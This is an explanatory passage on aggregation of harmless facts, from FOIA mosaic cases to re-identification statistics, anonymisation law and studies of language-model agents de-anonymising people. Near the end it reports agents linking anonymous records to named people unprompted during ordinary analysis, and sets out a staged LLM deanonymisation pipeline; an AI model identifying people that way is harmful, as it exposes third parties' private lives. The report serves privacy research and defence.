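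Courts have faced the same counting problem in police surveillance cases. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, and judges traditionally evaluated each step of an investigation separately. In United States v. Maynard (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that tracking a car by GPS for four weeks was a search, even though anyone could have seen each trip. The court borrowed the idea of considering the trips together from the FOIA cases, as *District of Columbia Jones and the Mosaic Theory* explains. The Supreme Court upheld the result in United States v. Jones (2012) because the police had physically attached the tracker, but five justices showed support for judging long-term monitoring as a whole. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court held that obtaining at least seven days of a phone's location records was a search. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had objected in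 2012 that judging surveillance as a whole gives judges no principled way to decide how long monitoring can last before it becomes a search, or which kinds of surveillance to add together.

### Asking for the ratings one unit at a time

*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) is the case closest to the problem of a span filter, because the Army itself considered each piece harmless. In July 1980 Jack Taylor, a reporter for *The Daily Oklahoman*, requested ratings for 168 battalions and separate commands, including all the Army's major combat units. Each unit had four ratings, for personnel, equipment on hand, equipment readiness and training, so he requested 672 numbers in all. An Army regulation stated that a single unit's ratings were unclassified.

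The Army's case depended on a chain of inferences. General James Moore explained that the four ratings determined a unit's overall rating, that the unit ratings revealed the condition of a division, and that the divisions together revealed the combat potential of the whole Army. The regulation supplied a formula for combining the ratings. General William Richardson gave an example that combined the ratings with public information. The Soviet Union presumably knew from open sources how many weapons a typical air-defence section had, so the equipment ratings would help it estimate how many each division could actually use.

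The Army's regulation classified a unit's overall rating as at least Confidential, but Moore said that this rating was typically the same as the lowest of the unit's four unclassified ratings. A reader with those four ratings could therefore usually work out a classified fact without data on any other unit. Under the keystone principle, the Army should have classified at least one of the four.

Even that might not have been enough. Suppose the overall rating always equals the worst of the four, and each area is equally likely to be the worst. If the Army withholds the training rating, the worst of the other three still matches the overall rating at least three times in four, because training alone is the worst at most a quarter of the time.

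The trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings. It doubted that they revealed much, since at least 25 factors went into each one. It also rejected the compilation argument, partly because different people could each request the ratings for one unit and, if the Army had to answer each request, combine the answers into the full table.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision. It relied on Richardson's statement that anyone collecting the ratings one by one would have been caught early, because staff would have referred any such request to headquarters, which would have refused it. General Edmund Thompson said the Army had to classify the information once the assembled answers would reveal overall readiness, whether the requests came together or unit by unit.

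These answers defend the Army's position by giving up the idea that single ratings were harmless. If headquarters would have refused a request for one unit, it was treating that unit's ratings as secret. Thompson's rule does allow early requests, but to apply it the Army would have to keep track of what it had already released to anyone. Within a week of learning of Taylor's request, headquarters had begun changing the regulation, and the revised version classified the ratings of single units too. Quist recommends this remedy, but the Army adopted it only after the request exposed the problem.

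The courts also disagreed about what was already public. The trial judge believed that Taylor had obtained some ratings by calling Army installations. The appeal judges found no evidence of this, because Taylor's statement said only that most commands had answered his questions about preparedness. They gave the three generals "the utmost deference". They took that phrase from *Halkin*, which had used it for the state secrets privilege and described the weight due to agencies' statements in FOIA cases as "substantial". The Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982) told agencies that the appeal ruling allowed them to protect a sensitive compilation whose parts were not necessarily classified.

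### Knowledge assembled from public sources

In Taylor's case, the Army still controlled the pieces, but in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing what a private writer had compiled. *The Progressive* planned to run an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, who said he had used only unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which it read as covering nuclear weapons information even when a private person produces it.

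A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred publication in March 1979. The magazine appealed, but in September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the order had been lawful. The magazine printed the article that November.

The order delayed one compiler for about six months. Someone else produced similar material during that time, as Quist's objection to classifying compilations would predict. A delay can still be useful if most people who might misuse the knowledge could not assemble it themselves, but the government would have to show that this was true of particular readers.

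### Deference and its critics

Judges have several reasons to defer to officials. An intelligence officer may know of other pieces that make an item dangerous, and explaining the danger in open court could reveal them. Publishing a record also can't be undone, whereas a court can order a withheld record released later. In *Halkin*, the judges refused to let the plaintiffs' lawyers see the secret evidence even under a protective order, because they feared an accidental leak. The Department of Justice adds in its FOIA guide that any prediction of harm is partly speculative, so courts ask whether it is reasonable, specific and plausible, and made in good faith.

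The guide also cites a 2017 ruling that let the government withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database where any subscriber could presumably have found the same material. The court accepted that the printouts could still reveal national security information that was not evident from them in isolation. One plausible reason is that the choice of documents would show what government lawyers were working on.

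David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the mosaic theory in 2005. In his summary, given in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he considered the theory "essentially valid" but objected that agencies applied it far too broadly and in ways that nobody could disprove. He thought these uses conflicted with FOIA's text and purpose, and he wanted judges to examine them more closely. Jaffer (2010) similarly argues in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that lawyers usually offer it as an argument for a particular result.

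An agency's claim that an item might complete some picture for some reader cannot be disproved, because there may always be another piece that the critic has not seen. The agency can also make the same claim about every item in every file. In OpEdNews' *Requester's Voice* (2014), a researcher describes how the FBI used this theory against about 70 of his requests at once. By his account, the FBI told the judge that complying would significantly damage national security, and asked for a delay of seven years.

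Deference is easier to defend on questions that officials are better placed than judges to answer, such as how much damage the discovery of a military weakness would do. But whether a bulletin contains summaries, or whether a library already has the entries, is an ordinary question of fact, and the Third Circuit was right to insist on answers. Whether a reader could draw the inference at all falls between these two kinds of question. Halperin offered to examine the titles in private and tell the judge what a foreign analyst could learn from them. He expected the titles to mislead such an analyst, because the president made many decisions outside the memorandum system. The judge refused the offer, so nobody tested the officials' prediction.

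### What a believable claim must specify

Pozen's objection suggests a practical test. A claim that harmless pieces add up should state the conclusion they support, the pieces involved, what is already public, and who could combine them. The Army came much closer to this in Taylor's case than the Justice Department did in the case about detainees:

| The claim must specify | Army ratings | Detainee names |
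|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | The readiness of each unit, each division and the whole Army | How the investigation was going and whom it had missed |
| The pieces | Four numbers for each of 168 units, with a formula for combining them | Names, dates, places and lawyers, with little explanation of what each would add |
| What is already public | Typical numbers of weapons; the courts disagreed about whether any ratings were out | Some names; detainees and their families could also speak |
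| Who could combine them | Foreign intelligence services, especially the Soviet Union's | Terrorist groups with some knowledge of their own members |

Someone can test a claim that contains these four things by giving one capable reader all the relevant public information, and another the same information plus the disputed record. If neither reaches the conclusion with the confidence that counts as a leak, the claim has probably failed. If both reach it, the public information is already enough, and withholding the record protects little. The claim is convincing when only the reader with the record succeeds. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a real adversary may be more skilled or have private information.

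In the orchestra's surprise party example, a good claim explains how a harmless detail would reveal the secret. "If the conductor learns the date, he can look up our only booking for that day and find the boathouse" is easy to check, and it is wrong if the booking list is private. "Anything about May might help him" is too vague to disprove, and accepting it would justify removing every notice from the board. The builder of a span filter can require a claim as specific as the first one before blocking text that looks harmless.

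A precise claim also makes the segregability rule usable again. An agency that has named the pieces can look for the smallest deletion that prevents the inference, such as removing the dates from a list of titles. If no small deletion works, as with the overlapping Army ratings, the agency has a specific reason to withhold the whole record.

The public part of the test needs care because officially confirming public information can itself do harm. In United States v. Zubaydah (2022), the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had held a prisoner in Poland, although a European court had already found that it had. The main concern was that foreign intelligence services would stop trusting the CIA to keep their cooperation secret. In Connell v. CIA (2024), the D.C. Circuit let the agency refuse to confirm or deny a classified connection to a detention camp at Guantánamo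 Bay, even though the requester pointed to public documents that suggested one. An agency that relies on harm from confirmation should say so, because that is different from claiming that a reader would learn something new.

### Requests in the age of language models

Language models make it easier to combine records released under different Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, argues in the graduate thesis *Leaving the FOIA Window Open* that FOIA was designed for paper but is now used to release data in bulk. Requesters do not have to explain why they want the records. Simmons warns that sophisticated actors can use this freedom, together with lawsuits and large requests, to reconstruct sensitive law-enforcement databases. Seldon reported on the thesis for Homeland Security Today in April 2026, in *Research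 Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*.

The warning is plausible, because the trial judge in Taylor's case described the same tactic before such tools existed. But it supports withholding a dataset only if the agency can name the conclusion the dataset would complete. Otherwise the agency could cite AI as another reason to say that anything might be dangerous. The requesters Simmons describes may also include journalists trying to find out what the agency does.

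Simmons recommends that agencies apply existing federal data-protection methods to FOIA releases and use AI to assess the risk before they publish. This could make mosaic claims easier to test. An agency could give a model its earlier releases and other public sources, then compare what the model infers with and without the new record. A judge could ask to see the results in private. Wilkinson, a reporter for FedScoop, writes that many of the AI tools agencies now describe are for narrower tasks, such as redacting records and finding relevant documents. She also quotes a critic who doubts that AI can make the decisions FOIA requires. A model could still help without making the final decision. If it infers the secret and shows which records it used, an official can check the reasoning and decide what to withhold.

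## Estimating how far ordinary attributes identify a person

Judging a mosaic claim about a state secret usually takes an expert who can say what a reader would infer. When the secret is a person's identity, a publisher can often estimate the risk before any attack. Published census counts by age, sex and area help the publisher estimate how many people share the details left in a text or record. If only one person does, anyone who knows those details about that person can pick out the record.

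### Counting in bits

In information theory, a fact that is true of a fraction p of the population carries log₂(1/p) bits, so each bit halves the number of candidates. A fact true of one person in four carries two bits. The bits of independent facts add up, so the ten facts of this kind in the earlier calculation about Marta carried 20 bits, and 2²⁰ is about a million, the number of people who could have written the text.

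Singling out one of about 340 million people, roughly the US population, takes log₂(340,000,000), or about 28.3 bits. Sex, birth date and postal area together provide more than that if every value is equally common:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
| Birth date (80 years of 365 days) | 29,200 | 14.8 |
| Postal area | 33,000 | 15.0 |
| All three | about 1.93 billion | 30.8 |

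Dividing 340 million people by 1.93 billion combinations gives an average of about 0.18 people per combination, so most combinations are empty. If people fell into the combinations at random, the chance that nobody else shared a given person's combination would be about e^(−0.18), or 84%.

Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, gets a slightly lower total of 29.7 bits and warns that adding the bits assumes independence. Assuming that every value is equally common causes a bigger error. In a population of 340 million, living in a postal area with 100,000 residents gives only 11.7 bits of information about a person, while living in one with 100 residents gives 21.7. The average over the whole population, Σ p log₂(1/p), is called the entropy. It is highest when all values are equally common, so real attributes carry less information on average than the table shows.

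### Why 87% became 63%

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 US census that the same three attributes (sex, full birth date and five-digit ZIP code, the US postal code) made 87.1% of the population likely to be unique. People still quote this figure, but Philippe Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) found only 63.3% in the 2000 census. Golle also got 61% for 1990, so the choice of census does not explain the gap. He could not explain it because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that the cause was the 1990 data, which gave ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands.

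A more likely reason is that they counted differently. Sweeney divided the residents of each ZIP code into age bands. The band from 19 to 24 has 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 possible combinations of sex and birth date. If a ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer residents in that band, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and if it had more, she counted none. This method doesn't account for people who share a combination by chance. When 4,380 people are spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them have a combination to themselves.

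Golle accounted for people who share a birthday by chance. He started from the number n of people with the same sex, ZIP code and birth year, and assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. The chance that none of the other n − 1 people has a given person's birthday is then (364/365)^(n−1). For the median person under 50, n was about 200, which gives a 58% chance of being unique. The chance rises steeply after 50 because fewer people of the same age remain.

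The difference in counting also fits their results for less precise details:

| Attributes | Sweeney (1990 census) | Golle (2000 census) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, ZIP code, full birth date | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| Sex, ZIP code, month and year of birth | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Sex, county, full birth date | 18% | 14.8% |

With ZIP codes and full birth dates, most age bands have fewer people than possible combinations, so Sweeney's method counts everyone in them as unique and the total is too high. With only the month and year of birth, the band from 19 to 24 has 144 combinations, and most people live in places with far more than 144 residents of that age. Her method counts none of those residents as unique, although a few are, so the total is slightly too low.

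Sweeney's 87% is close to the 84% from the simple calculation only by accident. The simple calculation accounts for people sharing a birthday by chance but assumes that people are evenly distributed. Sweeney used the real distribution but ignored these coincidences. ZIP code populations ranged from 1 to 112,167 in 1990. Most people live in the crowded ZIP codes, where somebody else is more likely to share their birthday, so an estimate that accounts for both effects is lower.

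Golle's figures also show how much harder people are to identify when a publisher makes one detail less precise. Removing the day of birth cuts the share of people who are unique from 63.3% to 4.2%, and removing the month as well cuts it to 0.2%. But some people remain easier to identify than these averages suggest. Sweeney found that 26.5% of North Dakotans were still likely to be unique when only the month and year of birth were given, and that one Illinois ZIP code had only two Black women. People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. In Golle's data, sex, county and full birth date make 14.8% of Americans unique, but 43.6% are in a group of five or fewer.

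Average bits can mislead in the same way. The popular rule that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth (2³³ is about 8.6 billion) holds only if all values are equally common, as Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) point out in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. Even with 40 bits of entropy, an attacker would correctly match anywhere from 45% to 99% of the world's people, depending on how uneven the values are. Rare values raise the average but don't help distinguish the many people who share common ones. Across 400 datasets, predictions from entropy alone had a typical error of 18.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a model that also accounted for the unevenness.

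### The chance that a match is correct

A publisher may need to know the risk to one particular person. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the example of an insurer that releases records on 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee's sex, ZIP code, birth date and diagnosis. The insurer replies that the record might belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out. The strength of this reply depends on how many people in the whole population share those details, which releasing only a sample does not change.

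Their model estimates it in five steps:

1. Estimate from the sample how common each value of each attribute is.
2. Estimate how closely each pair of attributes is related, such as age and marital status.
3. Join these estimates with a Gaussian copula, a formula that builds a joint distribution from the separate ones and their pairwise correlations. This gives p, the chance that a random person has the exact combination in the record.
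4. Calculate the chance that none of the other n − 1 people in the population has it, which is (1 − p)^(n−1).
5. Calculate the chance that a match is correct. If two other people share the combination, for instance, a guess is right one time in three. Averaging over every possible number of matches gives (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np).

For a rare combination of attributes in a large population, the chance that a person is unique is about e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of other people who match. The chance that a match is correct is about (1 − e^(−λ)) / λ.

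In 1997, Sweeney used sex, ZIP code and birth date to find the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. The model gives a 58% chance that Weld was unique (λ of about 0.54) and a 77% chance that the match was correct. If the record had also shown that he had five children, the match would have been 99.8% certain.

The same arithmetic works for a redacted message. Suppose Eastmere has 8,000 residents, one person in 2,000 is a vet, and one in 250 comes from Norway. If the two facts are independent, the expected number of other Norwegian vets in town is 8,000 / (2,000 × 250) = 0.016, so a match to Marta would be right about 99% of the time. She could still be identified if the town's name were removed, because the message also mentions twin boys and a cello. At the same rates, a country of 60 million people would have about 120 Norwegian vets. If one person in 200 has twin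 boys and one in 500 plays the cello, the expected number of other people in the country who match all four facts is about 0.001.

Rocher and colleagues tested their model on 210 populations drawn from five census and survey sources. Given a 1% sample, its estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average. When it rated a person as more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 7% of the time. They calculated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The paper's abstract applies this figure to Americans in general, although the calculation covers only Massachusetts.

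An attacker still has to know all 15 attributes and connect them to a name, and an exact match fails if one of them is out of date. A technique that works on a small group may also work less well on a large population. In an example from the 2025 paper, a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify about 21% in a group of 10,000.

### Places and times

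A few of the thousands of details in a record of someone's movements are usually enough to single the person out. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of mobile phone data on 1.5 million people, with each person's location recorded hourly and as precisely as the phone company's antennas allowed. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. Someone could learn four points from dated photographs, or from messages that mention a dentist's appointment or a delayed train.

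Making the data less precise helped much less than it does with birth dates. The unique share fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would lower it by only about a fifth. This is probably because four exact points carry far more information than an attacker needs, so plenty remains after the publisher blurs each one.

Critics replied that people would be harder to single out in larger datasets. Khaled El Emam, a health-data researcher, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye showed in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021) that his method always gives the lowest possible figure, because it assumes that everyone who is not unique shares their points with exactly one other person. They tested the method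 on their own data, using two points per person. From the results for 200,000 people, it predicted that 30% of a million people would be unique, but about 70% were.

Farzanehfar and colleagues estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The estimate relies on a statistical model, but they also proved a lower bound that needs fewer assumptions. The share of people who are unique falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line extended from the decline measured near one million people must stay below the true curve. At 60 million people, the line gives 22% for four points and 87% for five. The four-point bound is far below the 93% estimate, but it would still be more than 13 million people.

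### k-anonymity on a small table

k-anonymity is a rule about combinations. A release is k-anonymous if every record in it shares its indirect identifiers with at least k − 1 other records. The publisher gets there by making values coarser, for example by replacing birth dates with ten-year age groups, and by dropping records that still stand out. A reader who knows only a person's indirect identifiers then has at best a one-in-k chance of choosing the right record.

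Suppose six members of Marta's orchestra missed a concert, and the organiser publishes their reasons twice, grouped in different ways:

| Release | Group | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| First | Aged 30–39, north of the river | Job interview, holiday, flu |
| First | Aged 40–49, south of the river | Stage fright, stage fright, stage fright |
| Second | String players | Job interview, stage fright, stage fright |
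| Second | Wind players | Holiday, flu, stage fright |

Each release is 3-anonymous, but the first alone reveals why everyone in their forties missed the concert. A reader who knows that Jonas is 45, lives south of the river and missed the concert learns that he has stage fright, without knowing which record is his. Sweeney's paper has a sample table with the same problem. If its birth dates are cut to years, two Black women born in 1965 become indistinguishable, but the table still shows that both have hypertension.

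The second release exposes Marta, a 34-year-old cellist who lives north of the river. Her employer knows that she missed the concert. The employer learns from the first release that her reason was a job interview, a holiday or flu. The second release shows that it was a job interview or stage fright, so the employer can conclude that it was the job interview.

A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least l different sensitive values. It would stop the organiser from publishing a group in which everyone has stage fright. But if one of those three members had instead missed the concert for a wedding, every group in both releases would contain at least two reasons, and Marta's employer could still find hers in the same way. Both rules apply to one release at a time, just as a span filter applies to one piece of text.

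k-anonymity is also hard to achieve when records are detailed. If 15 attributes make almost everyone unique, a publisher has to blur or remove most of them to form groups of even five. Free text is harder still, because it has no fixed columns, and someone must first decide which of its details count as indirect identifiers.

### A list to delete or a risk to judge

Privacy laws usually exempt anonymous data, so they need a test for when data is anonymous. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, gives hospitals and insurers two tests. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, they delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, all parts of dates except the year, and most locations more specific than a state. They may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover, and they must put everyone aged 90 or over in one group.

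The list works well for basic demographics. Even an area with 20,000 residents has about 125 people for each combination of sex and birth year, if ages are spread evenly over 80 years. But like Privacy Filter's categories, the list omits attributes such as occupation, nationality and hobbies, so it would not protect Marta if her message were a patient note.

Safe Harbor has a second condition that covers some of these cases. The hospital must not actually know that someone could use the remaining information, alone or in combination, to identify the patient. The US health department gives the example of a patient whose recorded occupation is former president of the state university. A span filter can delete the identifiers that Safe Harbor lists, but a person or another tool has to check this condition.

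The other tests call for a judgement of the risk that remains:

| Standard | When the data passes | What the judgement includes |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA expert determination | A qualified expert finds that the risk of identification is very small and documents why | Other information reasonably available to the expected recipient |
| Recital 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use | Cost, time, current technology and its development |
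| UK motivated-intruder test | A determined and competent person without specialist skills would fail to identify anyone | Public sources, enquiries and, in recent guidance, language models |

The calculations in this section can support all three judgements, but none of the standards sets a general numerical limit, so organisations choose their own. Krčo and colleagues note that the UK standard for health data is k-anonymity with k = 5. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts a re-identification risk of up to 5%, according to Farzanehfar and colleagues. If that risk means the chance of a correct guess, the UN's limit is four times as strict, because a group of five allows a 20% chance.

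A list is simple to apply, and a hospital can easily show that it complied. A judgement can take combinations of attributes into account, but two experts may disagree, and the answer can change after publication. For example, a release that passed the UK regulator's test some years ago might fail it today because the test now includes language models.

### The same text in different hands

Readers have different auxiliary information, and the EU's highest court has ruled that the legal status of data can vary with it. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB kept the key linking codes to names, and Deloitte had no access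 to it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

In September 2025, the court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. For Deloitte, the answer depended on whether it could reasonably identify the writers, including by combining the comments with other information. But the SRB still had to tell the writers about any recipients of their data, even if the data was anonymous to Deloitte, because that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify the writers when it collected the comments.

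In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a package to cut businesses' compliance costs. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. A later recipient's ability to identify the person would not by itself make the information personal for that organisation. This matters for aggregation because the organisation that holds a harmless-looking piece of information is often not the one that can combine it with others.

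EU governments have not accepted the new definition. They announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. The governments still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, and the existing definition remains in force until a change is adopted.

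## Trying to re-identify people from stripped records

Researchers try to re-identify people in records without names to test whether a real attacker could find the same details elsewhere, connect them to a name and notice when a match is wrong. Counting how many people share a set of details does not show this.

### Matching film ratings

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better recommendation system. It had replaced each subscriber's name with a number and kept only the films, ratings and dates. A single rating identifies almost nobody, because hundreds of people have usually given the same film the same rating.

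Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber's viewing to find that person's record. Their method has three steps:

1. Score every record against the films the attacker knows about. A film adds more to the score if its rating and date in the record are close to what the attacker knows. The method multiplies each film's contribution by 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so rare films count for more.
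2. Take the gap between the best and second-best scores and divide it by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result is called the eccentricity.
3. Accept the best record if the eccentricity is above 1.5. Otherwise, report that there is no match.

Suppose the attacker knows that Jonas watched two films, one rated by 100 subscribers and the other by 100,000. With natural logarithms the weights are 0.22 and 0.09, so the rare film counts two and a half times as much. If the best record scores 0.60, the second-best scores 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the eccentricity is 2.5 and the method accepts the match. If the second-best record scored 0.50 instead, the eccentricity would be 1 and the method would reject the match.

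The last step matters because Netflix published records for only about one subscriber in eight, and some record always scores highest even when the right one is missing. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the method again, it usually reported correctly that the record was absent. The method also tolerates mistakes, because a wrong film lowers a record's score without ruling it out.

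| What the attacker knows | Subscribers singled out |
|---|---|
| Eight films, two of them possibly wrong, with dates within 14 days | 99% |
| Two films, with dates within three days | 68% |
| Eight films outside the 500 most rated, two of them possibly wrong, with no dates | 84% |

For these figures, the researchers took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records and added errors. They also tried the method with the public ratings of a few dozen people on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). It matched two of them to Netflix records, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while nearly all the others scored 2 or less. Gaps that large are very unlikely to be accidents, though nobody confirmed either match. One of the matched records contained ratings of political and religious films that the person had not rated publicly. The sample was too small to give a success rate.

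A span filter would have found nothing to remove from these records. Applying k-anonymity would have made the ratings useless for the contest, because most subscribers' records were not even moderately similar to anyone else's.

### The AOL searches

Two months before the Netflix release, AOL had published 20 million searches made by more than 650,000 users over three months. It replaced each user's name with a number but left the searches as people had typed them. In The New York Times, Barbaro and Zeller's *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (2006) described how the two reporters identified one of these users. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular housing development. The reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006)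 reports that one of them said they had found her easily.

She confirmed the searches were hers when a reporter read some of them to her, according to iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records*. AOL withdrew the file and apologised, but other people had already copied it.

The AOL case is better verified than the Netflix study, but it is weaker evidence that aggregation identifies people, because part of the failure was a missed span. A detector that removed every "Arnold" would have made the reporters' work harder.

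### The same attacks with language-model agents

Both attacks took skill or patience. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed and tuned a formula, and the reporters worked through hundreds of searches. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated both attacks with agents, language models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own.

The Netflix test used three random pools of 1,000 subscribers. For each subscriber, the agent received between two and eight films from that person's record, with half the ratings off by one star and the dates off by up to 21 days. Its instructions, written in plain language, were to compare films, ratings, dates and overall patterns. It could write and run code but not search the web.

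| Films known | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% or 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% or 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% or 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% or 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Ko and colleagues ran the older method with two limits on how far apart the dates could be, which gave results of 56.0% and 60.2%. They emphasise the 56.0%, but 60.2% is the fairer comparison because that run allowed for date errors of 21 days, the largest they had added. Claude 4.5's result with two films varied by about 19 points either way across the three pools. It often did not narrow several candidates to one, while GPT-5 used weak hints, such as slightly closer dates, to choose. The success rate counts only correct matches, so it does not show how often a model chose the wrong record.

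With four or more films, the older method was already right over 90% of the time, so the agents had little room to improve on it. More importantly, nobody had to design a formula for the agents. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones are now in use. But a pool of 1,000 is much easier to search than the 480,189 records Netflix released.

For the AOL test, a language model first discarded histories in which people seemed to have searched for their own names. The researchers then chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent built on Google's Gemini searched the web for the people behind them and produced ten identities that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. One history pointed to a specialised profession, some local institutions and certain kinds of venue. Only one person in the public records fitted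 this combination, although many people fitted each clue.

These ten cases are better evidence of aggregation than Thelma Arnold's, because the filter removed people who had searched for their own names. But they do not show that an agent could identify a quarter of AOL's users, because the researchers had picked promising histories. Unlike Arnold, none of the ten people confirmed the match.

Ko and colleagues could check their results more firmly in a small test on ChatGPT conversations from their own research group. They masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 conversations and gave them all to an agent together. The agent correctly named one member of the group, which had at most 12 users, by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of events. It could only narrow the possibilities for the other conversations.

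### Identifying people without being asked

An agent may also identify someone when the user has not asked it to. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink to measure how often this happens. Each test has two invented ten-row tables, one with identified people and one with anonymous records, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, two of which contain rare values that reveal the overlap.

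The researchers kept the tables the same and changed the request. In the first version, the user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who review products spend more. In the second, the user asked the agent to find any customer who appeared in both tables, and in the third, to find one particular customer in the anonymous records. The results table shows how often each model linked the right person, averaged over 60 tests for each type of request.

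| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find one particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

A filter that checked the business question would have no reason to block it, and neither table alone identifies the anonymous person. Claude 4.5 still identified the person in about three-quarters of the tests, apparently as a by-product of comparing the tables thoroughly.

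Instructing the models not to link records through shared attributes nearly stopped this. On the ordinary analysis tasks, Claude 4.5's linkage rate fell from 77% to 7%, o4-mini's from 40% to 5% and GPT-5's from 13% to zero. Their scores for completing the analysis also fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, to 92% for Claude 4.5, 77% for GPT-5 and 75% for o4-mini.

Task scores fell most when the user asked the model to identify a particular person. Claude 4.5's score fell from 99% to 45%, which Ko and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal. But the instruction told the models to refuse such requests, so the smaller losses on ordinary analysis better indicate how much the instruction hurts legitimate users.

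Ten-row tables with one planted match are much easier to link than real company databases, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents expose people in practice. They do show that an agent can still expose someone when its task has a harmless purpose.

### From rating tables to ordinary text

The Netflix method needs data in columns, which online posts and redacted messages do not have. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to work with free text instead. In their main test, they tried to match 987 profiles on the professional networking site LinkedIn to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. They knew the right answers because these users had linked to LinkedIn in their Hacker News profiles. Before the test, a language model removed the links, names and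 other direct identifiers.

The attack has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads each person's posts and summarises the details that might identify them, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the 100 closest accounts.
3. **Reason.** One model picks the likeliest account from the 100 or declines to choose. A stronger model then compares the two profiles in detail.
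4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attacker ignores matches below a chosen threshold.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision, the share of proposed matches that are right, but lowers recall, the share of all the people sought whom the attack correctly identifies.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
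| Extraction and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning stage matters most when the attacker can tolerate few mistakes, but it also helps in large pools. In a separate comparison, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2% when the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000.

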